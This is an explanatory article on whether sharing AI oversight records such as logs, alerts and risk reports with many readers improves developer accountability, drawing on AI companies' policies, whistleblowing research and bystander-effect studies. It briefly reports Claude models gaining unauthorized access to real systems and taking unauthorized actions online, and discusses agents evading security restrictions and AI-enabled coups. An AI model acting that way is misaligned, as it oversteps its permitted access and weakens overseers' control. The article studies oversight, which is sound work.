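# Does sharing AI oversight records with many people strengthen or weaken accountability?

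## What are AI oversight records, and who receives them now?

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep records of how those systems behave and how well people and software supervise them. An oversight record is any record made to check an AI system or its developer, such as a log, test transcript, alert, audit, risk report or incident report. Some never leave the team that produced them. Others go to a company's whole staff, to outside reviewers or onto a public website.

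People disagree about whether a wider readership makes a developer more likely to correct its faults. With more readers, somebody is more likely to notice a problem, but more people may also assume that somebody else is dealing with it. Much depends on how the records are distributed. Broadcasting means giving the same record to many people without assigning any of them a task, while targeted distribution means sending it to people chosen for what they can do with it. Most companies do some of both.

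### Kinds of record and who writes them

The rawest oversight records are logs, which software generates automatically to record what a system did and when. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its plans for logging in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Once its models can automate much of AI research, the company intends to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, meaning both employees and AI systems.

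An alert is activity that a monitoring system has flagged. In Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out long, multi-step tasks, a second filter removes false alarms and about 50 runs a week then go to human researchers, according to the personal site ai.rud.is (2026). A test transcript records what a model received, reasoned and did during an evaluation. Transcripts accumulate quickly. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in connection with three security incidents, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives.

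Staff write the longer documents. A system card, such as OpenAI's for its o3 model, accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A periodic risk report assesses the overall risk from a company's models and safeguards together. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) is based on eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In one section of the chapter, Claude reviews the assessment. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

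Incident reports describe something that went wrong. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report of a Claude model taking unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both.

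Audits and external reviews come at least partly from outside the company. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept the main procedural promises in its policy, but not whether the outcomes were good. Other outsiders assess the substance of its risk reports, but they depend heavily on what the company gives them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's own internal report. The company under review therefore writes most of the evidence, a weakness that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared to grading one's own homework.

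### From record to correction

An actor is accountable to someone when it must explain its conduct to them and they can judge the explanation and impose consequences.

Some of these parts can be present without the others, as in the correspondence about Anthropic's incidents. The company only partly answered a congressman's questions. The Office of Rep. Casar replied that it still did not know which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, what prompts the models had received, or whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. Casar can judge the answers and publicize that judgment, but a single member of Congress cannot compel better answers or impose a penalty on his own.

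Making records visible therefore provides material for the explanation but does not change the other parts of accountability. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, drew the same distinction for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings do not influence decisions about development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that outside evaluators make the company's accountability easier to verify while the company remains responsible for safety. This is a fair description of what an outside reader adds, but it leaves open who would impose a consequence if the verification went badly.

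A record does its work when it leads to corrective action, meaning a change to a model, safeguard, process or decision that removes or reduces the recorded fault. Between the record and a confirmed correction lie six steps:

1. Someone reads the record.
2. The reader understands it well enough to recognize the fault.
3. Someone takes responsibility for dealing with it.
4. That person has the power to act, or can reach somebody who has.
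5. They act.
6. Someone checks whether the action worked.

A problem can go unfixed even after a monitor flags it. If an agent gets around a security restriction, a researcher may never open the flagged run, or may mistake it for an ordinary bug. She may understand what happened but assume the security team already has a ticket for it. She may take it on and find that only another department can change the restriction. Someone may also write a patch that doesn't work and never test it.

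Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of a confirmed correction is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆, where each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. In an invented example where every step succeeds 80 percent of the time, about 26 percent of recorded faults lead to a confirmed correction. If the company sends the record to so many people that somebody is certain to read it, the figure rises to 33 percent. But if the larger audience also makes people less ready to take the problem on, and the third step drops from 80 percent to 60, the result is about 25 percent, slightly worse than before the wider distribution. Distribution acts most directly on the first step, and it can raise or lower the chances of the others.

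Two arrangements affect the later steps. A named owner is a specific person or team that must decide what to do about a finding. A duty to respond requires an answer to the finding by a deadline, either a plan or reasons for doing nothing.

### Anthropic's distribution scheme

Anthropic has described in unusual detail who reads its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its subject-matter experts write a draft, and the company asks for comments from staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two approve the report and make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. After they decide, the report, their decisions and the internal comments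 go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board. The table lists who receives what under version 3.4 of the policy.

| Recipient | Version received | Task under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Report with internal comments and any outside ones | Approve it and decide on development and deployment |
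| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Report, decisions and internal comments, after approval | Approve it in one special case; the Trust can also request an external review |
| At least 200 employees | Final report, unredacted | None assigned |
| All regular-clearance staff | Minimally redacted report | None assigned |
| External reviewers | Report with only legally necessary redactions | Publish a written assessment |
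| The public | Redacted report | None |

The special case arises when a decision to go ahead depends in major part on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, only the two people whose decisions the report explains have the power to act on it. A board has other ways to hold a chief executive accountable, but the policy does not tie their use to anything in a risk report.

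Anthropic narrowed access to the unredacted final report when it introduced the 200-employee minimum. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, all regular-clearance staff were to receive that report. Version 3.4, effective July 8, instead set a minimum of 200 employees. Anthropic explained in the change notes that some information is both material to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need tighter internal limits, especially as the company grows. Regular-clearance staff outside the smaller group now get a version with some material removed.

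Anthropic does not give the 200 employees a job or describe how it chooses them. The one use it mentions for a large internal readership is that employees who have seen the full report can object if the public version hides too much. Such an objection could matter a good deal, because Anthropic must commission a full external review whenever a report covers models above its threshold for automated AI research and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The formal decision, however, belongs to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust. The employees can help with the first two steps described above but have no assigned part in the third.

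Anthropic has at times assigned particular readers to review its risk reports. For its pilot risk report in 2025, it opened the redacted text to its technical employees generally and asked two specific readers, its internal Stress-Testing Team and METR, to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Version 3.0 still provided for "separate internal reviewers" who would give comprehensive feedback on each report. In version 3.4, the company commits to soliciting comprehensive internal feedback, but it no longer assigns reviewers or says whom it will ask. In practice, the same people may well be doing the same work.

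Staff do have one channel that comes with a duty to act. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they choose, and can send the report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take corrective action if the report holds up, update the board every quarter, and protect employees who report from retaliation. This channel comes much closer to the full six-step chain than circulating the risk report does, but it covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks Anthropic followed every procedure and still underestimated a risk can only offer comments, which nobody has to answer by any date.

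In a full review, Anthropic sends external reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It can split the report among several reviewers as long as at least one sees each part. Reviewers assess the reasoning, state where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce risk and judge whether the public redactions were reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic says it will not otherwise restrict what they publish. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, and neither they nor their organization may have a financial interest in the company. The policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to answer their recommendations, although reporting laws in some places impose additional duties.

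In practice, the terms of reviews have varied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for one examination of the February 2026 report, METR had access to five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, a stricter condition than the policy describes for a full review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future. Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access.

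Members of the public get the least. Anthropic may redact records for legal reasons or to protect its intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, and since version 3.4 it must disclose that each redaction exists. The public version of the August report omits specific weaknesses in agent monitoring, ai.rud.is noted, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Public readers learn that the gaps exist but cannot tell how serious they are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for a few outside evaluators as the substitute for publishing everything relevant to safety, which it says the company cannot do. The evaluators see the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions.

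### Other companies

OpenAI has also moved toward sharing records with selected outside readers. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company said that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided which findings to include. In September 2026 it published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include time to fix problems before the findings are published. People who can change the system therefore see the record first, and everyone else learns about the fault later.

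Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that would work inside the company on specific assignments, a fairly pure form of targeted distribution. Transluce, for instance, has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation, and will report to both the company and the public, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

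Critics think outside assessors get too little access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organizations seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Von Arx said that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. An evaluator who sees only the records a company selected has no easy way to learn which ones it left out.

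In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reached one of its capability thresholds and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This statement of intent was much less detailed than Anthropic's list of recipients.

METR instead ran a single assessment across several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a joint report for the public. The joint report could include a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

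## Why might more readers mean more accountability?

### Spotting the fault

The simplest argument for giving a record to many people is that one of them may notice what the others missed. Suppose that each of *n* readers has the same chance *p* of spotting a fault, and that what one reader notices has no bearing on what another does. The chance that at least one of them spots it is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

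If each reader has probability *p* of noticing a fault, the chance that all *n* readers miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a fault is so subtle that each reader has only a 2 percent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of five readers notices it is about 10 percent. With 200 readers, the minimum number of Anthropic employees who get the unredacted risk report, that chance rises to 98 percent.

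Detection remains more likely than not even when people read casually. If each of the 200 readers' chance of spotting the fault falls to half a percent, the chance that at least one of them spots it is still 63 percent. But *n* is the number of people who actually read the relevant passage, and a company usually knows only how many received the report. If a quarter of the 200 got that far into a 186-page report, there would be 50 readers and, at the original chance per reader, a 64 percent chance of detection.

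It matters more that readers may not miss things independently. Colleagues tend to have similar training, rely on the same tests and agree about which failures are likely. Let *b* be the chance that a fault lies in a blind spot that all the readers share. The chance of detection becomes

(1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

which can never exceed 1 − *b*, however many people read the record. The table keeps *p* at 2 percent and shows what happens when *b* is 50 percent.

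| Readers | Chance of detection, no shared blind spot | Chance of detection, 50% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 32% |
| 200 | 98% | 49% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

If the readers may share a blind spot, going from 200 of them to 1,000 raises the chance of detecting the fault by about one percentage point. If the company instead kept its 200 readers and added five outside specialists who did not share the blind spot, each with a 20 percent chance of noticing the fault, the chance of detection would rise from 49 percent to about 83 percent. Past a certain point, then, a company gains more by adding a different kind of reader than by adding more of the same kind.

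The US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition systems, but for years it did not measure how their accuracy differed between demographic groups. It therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, as *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts. That changed only after an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, did its own audit. Extra readers of NIST's earlier results would have had little evidence of the disparity, because the results did not compare demographic groups.

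Company insiders may have blind spots for similar reasons. Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits tend to reflect the concerns of regulators and customers, so a company that sells policing software pays much more attention to what the police need than to the people they police. Anthropic's risk reports could have the same weakness, because readers cannot see a fault that the company never looked for or never wrote down.

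Within those limits, the detection argument is good. Having more readers makes it more likely that someone will read the record and recognize the fault, the first two steps toward correcting it, but doesn't by itself help with the later steps. The arithmetic gives the chance that somebody notices the fault, and that person may still say nothing.

### Contradicting a misleading account

When a company's leaders know about a fault and would rather others didn't, extra readers are useful even if they notice nothing new, because they can contradict a public account that leaves the fault out. This is the only use Anthropic mentions for its large internal readership. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism, to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Its policy does not address whether employees may reveal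 the contents of a redacted passage.

The same formula applies, with *p* now standing for the chance that a person who knows the truth speaks up. If that chance is 1 percent, there is about a 5 percent chance that someone in a group of five executives speaks up, and about an 87 percent chance that someone in a group of 200 employees does. These figures again assume that people act independently, which is even less plausible here. The employees may all own shares in the company, believe in its mission or fear for their jobs, and a shared motive for silence limits the benefit of adding people just as a shared blind spot does. They would also have to compare the full report with the public one, which nobody has asked them to do. If staff receive only the minimally redacted version, the comparison cannot reveal anything the company removed from both.

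Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of who exposes wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find who had first brought it to light, which was not always the person who became famous for it. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

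In about 30 percent of the cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17 percent, the largest share. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to police company accounts, together exposed less than a fifth.

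This is fairly strong support for having readers outside the official chain of oversight, since official readers may have a reason to hold back. Auditors had inside access and a formal role, but they also risked losing the client. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the account around that time, compared with about 15 percent of those whose clients' frauds came out some other way.

Dyck and colleagues also estimated that access to inside information raised a potential whistleblower's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points, although the effect disappeared when they gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines. Their explanation is that the effort of digging for information deters people only when the case is small. A journalist will spend months investigating a fraud as large as Enron's. Public readers might likewise uncover a spectacular AI failure without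 inside help, but finding more ordinary weaknesses would depend on people who already had the records.

Employees needed an incentive as well as access. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, and under US law a person who reports fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Employees in other industries presumably saw wrongdoing too, but they had less to gain by reporting it and often suffered badly when they did.

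The study does not settle how many people should see a record. Dyck and colleagues did not compare companies where many employees knew about a fraud with companies where few did, and they could not observe frauds that nobody caught or that a company stopped early. Fraud is also easier to denounce than a doubtful risk assessment. When these frauds came to light, the companies' shares fell by an average of about 20 percent within two days. An AI company whose employee disputes the wording of a risk report may face no comparable penalty.

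Well-informed insiders can help outsiders past the first two steps by telling them that a fault exists and where to look. They may also help with the fourth by taking the matter past their own managers to someone with the power to act. Facebook's own researchers had recognized problems with bias and misinformation, but the company suppressed their warnings, according to reports that Raji and colleagues cite. An outsider who hears such a warning may still not take it on, act on it or check the result.

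### Objecting together

An employee who would never object alone might object if she knew colleagues would join her. Whether she knows this can depend as much on how the company distributes a record as on how many people receive it.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell defined the idea in 1969, and the political scientist Michael Chwe later applied it to protest. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes a hypothetical case in which millions of people each want to march, but only if a million others march too. They all stay home if they expect no crowd and all march if they expect one, so either expectation turns out to be correct. To switch from staying home to marching, each of them must hear about the march and know that the others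 have heard about it too.

Suppose ten researchers all think a risk report understates a danger, and each would sign a letter of objection if at least four others would. If each reads the report alone and doesn't know what the others think, there may be no letter, even though twice as many people as necessary are ready to sign.

Experiments suggest that the effect can be large. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes an online game, run by Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues, in which players could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to earn more with a partner. When players knew that working together would pay but had no idea whether their partners knew, about 15 percent tried it. When they also had some information about what their partners knew, about 50 percent did. When a loudspeaker announced the news to both partners, 85 percent did.

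Nobody in that game could lose a job, so the jump from 15 to 85 percent is a poor guide to what a worried employee would do. There is some evidence from a more serious setting. Eric Arias tested an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. Chwe reports that it had a significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but no significant effect on those who listened at home on a CD. The hills determined which homes the loudspeaker reached, so Arias could not assign them at random, and other differences between the neighborhoods may explain part of the result. Still, everyone heard the same recording, and only the loudspeaker and meeting audiences knew that their neighbors were hearing it too.

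Sending a report to everyone does not automatically create common knowledge, where each person also knows that the others know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that an event must be visibly public. If the residents of an apartment building each peer through their curtains and see someone vandalizing the courtyard, they all know about it, but none of them knows that the others do. Two hundred employees who each get a confidential file are in much the same position unless they know who else is on the list, and Anthropic's policy does not state that they will. If the findings were presented at a meeting that all 200 attended, each employee would see that the others had heard them too.

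People also misjudge what others know. De Freitas and colleagues showed 57 participants cartoons of two security guards who both see a coffee spill. When the guards were in plain view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants accepted that each guard could be said to know that the other knew about the spill, and so on to any depth. When the guards were hidden from each other, 17.5 percent still accepted this, although nothing in the scene justified it. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it. In a company, someone who has spotted a fault could easily assume that her colleagues know about it too.

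Even a very public announcement makes only the report common knowledge. Each of the ten researchers still would not know whether the other nine had read the crucial section, let alone whether they disagreed with it. To learn that, they would have to see one another's objections. Under Anthropic's policy, staff comments on a draft risk report go to the company's leaders, but the policy does not provide for sharing them with the rest of the staff, though employees may talk among themselves. A shared page of comments might do more to encourage joint action than another few hundred copies of the report.

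A reporting system can even coordinate objectors without telling a wide audience anything. Chwe describes Callisto, a system for survivors of sexual assault that was then in development. A survivor could upload evidence and have the system forward it to the authorities only if another person named the same perpetrator, so that nobody had to be the sole accuser. An AI company could similarly hold employees' concerns about a risk report and release them once, say, five people had raised the same one. This would need far less publicity than an all-staff email and would address the fear of objecting alone more directly.

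Common knowledge matters mainly for the third and fourth steps. People are more willing to take on a problem when they expect others to join them, and a group can put pressure on a manager who would ignore one person. The earlier steps have to come first, because researchers cannot coordinate about a fault they have not understood, and a successful protest does not guarantee that anyone checks the eventual fix. The argument also applies only when a group can act more effectively than one person. If a single bug report would be enough, knowing that 199 colleagues have seen the same problem may be a reason to leave it to them.

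### Deterring misconduct and spreading power

Readers can affect a company's behavior before there is any fault to record. A company that cares only about money will run a safety test if the test costs less than the expected cost of skipping it, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure. Suppose the test costs $1 million and exposure would cost $5 million. If we use the figures for a possible shared blind spot and assume that anyone who notices the omission reports it, the expected cost of skipping the test is about $240,000 with five readers, so the company skips it. With 200 readers, the expected cost is about $2.5 million, so the company runs the test. If exposure would cost the company nothing, more readers would not change its decision.

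Deterrence is hard to measure because misconduct that never happens leaves no trace. Dyck and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not show which kinds of scrutiny had prevented frauds. Anthropic does appear to expect a similar effect on itself. It publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for reducing risk, and shares the document with all full-time employees. It hopes that publicly grading its progress will act as a "forcing function" for work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. The goals are not binding and the company can change them, although it says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to meet them.

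Some researchers want wider access so that a small group cannot use advanced AI to take control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three dangers. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that others then use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer networks.

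Employees have exposed many frauds, partly because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work. If AI agents take over that work, fewer people will come across such evidence, and staff will learn what a company is doing mainly from the records it chooses to show them. A distribution list for oversight records that seems generous today, when employees also know a great deal informally, could leave them badly informed in a few years.

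Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarizes proposed remedies that include sharing information about what models can do, how they are supposed to behave and how companies use their computing power. The remedies also include testing by several independent groups, audits for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and their training code, and security strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering with a model. Such security is compatible with letting more people read the records, because a person can have permission to read a log without permission to alter the system that produced it.

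Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a broader case against secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He argues that building it in secret would increase the risks of losing control of it and of concentrating power in a few hands.

Kokotajlo expects rivals to race as fast as they can whether or not breakthroughs are disclosed, though he used to accept the usual objection that such news makes them race harder. He notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If secrecy tends to keep information from overseers but not from rivals, it weakens oversight and provides little protection in return. The comparison is less convincing for competing companies, which don't have Soviet-style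 spy networks and might learn something useful from a disclosure. But they would learn much more from a description of training methods than from a record of what a model did wrong and who was supervising it.

Checking power depends on whether the readers are independent of the people they are reading about. Wider distribution can strengthen the fourth step by getting a record to someone who can overrule a company's leaders, but it does not oblige that person to take up the problem or see it through. Two hundred employees who all answer to the same chief executive have little formal power over him, however alarming the report. A regulator might do more with a single copy if it has the legal authority to intervene and someone on its staff who can understand the record.

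## Does telling many people make each one less likely to act?

The calculation that favors a large readership assumes that an employee who finds a fault is just as likely to report it when 199 colleagues have the same document as when she has the only copy. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions since the 1960s and have mostly found them false. People are often less likely to act when others could act too, a pattern known as the bystander effect. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because many people share the duty to act.

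Each of 200 readers may be much less likely to act than a single reader would be, but the chance that at least one of them acts may still be higher. A drop in each reader's likelihood of acting therefore isn't enough reason for a company to send its records to fewer people.

### One bystander and many

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched a man kill Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. Much of the story was wrong. Six people witnessed parts of the attack and two called the police, Steven Pinker writes in a 2025 book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist. But the original report led two psychologists to begin the research into why a crowd might do nothing.

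Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room to discuss personal problems with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of them appeared to have a seizure and begged for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. Among students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85 percent went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

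Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding what to do, rather than indifferent. They argued that the presence of other witnesses makes that decision harder because responsibility and blame for doing nothing are shared, and somebody else may already have gone for help. An employee reading a confidential report at her desk could reason the same way, perhaps without realizing it. The students said afterward that the other listeners had not affected their behavior, so a company could not rule out the effect by asking its staff.

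Darley and Latané calculated the victim's chance of getting help with the same formula that gives the chance of detecting a fault, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the chance that each person helps. The table applies it to the moment when the voice cut out.

| People who heard the seizure | Chance that each one had gone for help | Chance that at least one had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
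| 5 | 31% | 84% |

With five listeners instead of one, each person's chance of helping fell by almost two-thirds, but the victim's chance of getting help from anyone barely changed. Help did come more slowly in the larger groups. After 45 seconds, about half the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, but none of those who thought four others were listening had. These groups are hypothetical because each session had only one real participant, and the figures for one and five listeners come from just 13 students each. Still, a large group can make up for a steep drop in each person's willingness to act. For 200 people to be less likely to produce a response than one person who acts 85 percent of the time, each one's chance of acting would have to drop below 1 percent.

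Later experiments mostly confirmed the effect on individuals. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of about a third of a standard deviation (*g* = −0.35). Roughly, if half of people would help when alone, about 35 percent would help when others were present.

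The bystander effect varies a lot between situations. The Psychologist describes an experiment, also led by Peter Fischer, in which a man became violent toward a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 percent of those who were with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Across the literature, Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous or the bystanders were not strangers, and stronger when the others were only virtually present.

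These findings have mixed implications for oversight records. The staff of an AI company are colleagues, which should make each of them more likely to act. But a questionable paragraph on page 140 of a risk report does not look like an emergency, and each reader cannot see most of the others, which should make them less likely to act.

The best evidence on real groups comes from street cameras. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 91 percent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so the victim usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10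 percent.

This is strong evidence against the idea that crowds do nothing, but it applies only partly to documents. Everyone near a street fight can see both the fight and whether anyone has stepped in. People who each receive a file are more like the students on the intercom, who had to guess whether anyone else had helped.

### The volunteer's dilemma

People may hold back even when they all want the problem fixed. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed why in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma.

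Suppose *n* people know about a fault. If at least one of them acts, everyone gets a benefit *b*. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A person who was the only one to know would act, since *b* − *c* is more than zero. In a group, each person would rather someone else acted.

If the people cannot coordinate and are all in the same position, we can look for a probability of acting, *p*, that none of them has a reason to change. At that probability, acting and waiting must be equally good for each person. Otherwise, everyone would act or everyone would wait, and in either case any one person would do better by switching.

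A person who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who waits gets *b* only if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people acts, which has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two are equal when

*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹]

Dividing by *b* and rearranging gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, so each person acts with probability

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

and the chance that nobody acts is

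(1 − *p*)ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. The table shows the result when the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit.

| People who know | Chance that each one acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 1.6 | 20% |

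In this model, unlike on the street, adding people makes it more likely that nobody helps. That chance rises toward *c*/*b*, which is 20 percent here, but never exceeds it. Going from two people to ten adds 13 percentage points, and going from ten to 200 adds only three more. If the model is right, a company that already sends a report to ten people would only slightly increase the risk that nobody acts by sending it to 200.

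The average number of people who act is about the same in every row and is more than enough, but they can't coordinate. With 200 people, two or more do the same job about 48 percent of the time, and nobody does it 20 percent of the time.

In the model, the downside of acting also matters more than the size of the group. If the downside of speaking up, such as annoying a manager, is 80 percent as large as the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 64 percent with two people and 80 percent with 200.

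In the laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Goeree and colleagues could explain this difference by adding some randomness to the model of people's choices. If each person has a small chance of volunteering for reasons the theory leaves out, a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who does.

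Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. Her participants played once, for a benefit of €10 and a cost of either €5 or €8. In a group of 103 people with the lower cost, the theory predicts that fewer than 1 percent will volunteer and that there is a 50 percent chance of having no volunteer. In fact 21 percent volunteered, so about 22 people each paid €5 when only one volunteer was needed. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, but only 67 percent of groups of three did at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher one. The cost made no significant difference in the larger groups, which counts against the model's emphasis on it, although the €3 difference between the two costs is small compared with a damaged career.

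People in a group may also delay volunteering. Kopányi-Peuker reviews an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to produce one volunteer. About 84 percent of groups succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those cases the volunteer came forward at the last moment. People who receive a risk report usually have no deadline, so they could wait a long time.

The most encouraging result comes from *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025). The researchers hired more than 2,000 people on an online job site to rate comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate 30 more. If anyone agreed, everyone on the team would get a €0.90 bonus. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When a worker's bonus depended only on her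 own decision, 68 percent did. Sharing the task therefore reduced volunteering by about 15 percentage points, but the number of people sharing it made little difference.

Team size did matter when Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the money. People who work on AI safety presumably think their work has a purpose, so they may behave more like the first set of workers. But those workers agreed to about 15 minutes of harmless work, and none had to tell a manager that he was wrong.

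### What readers think the others know

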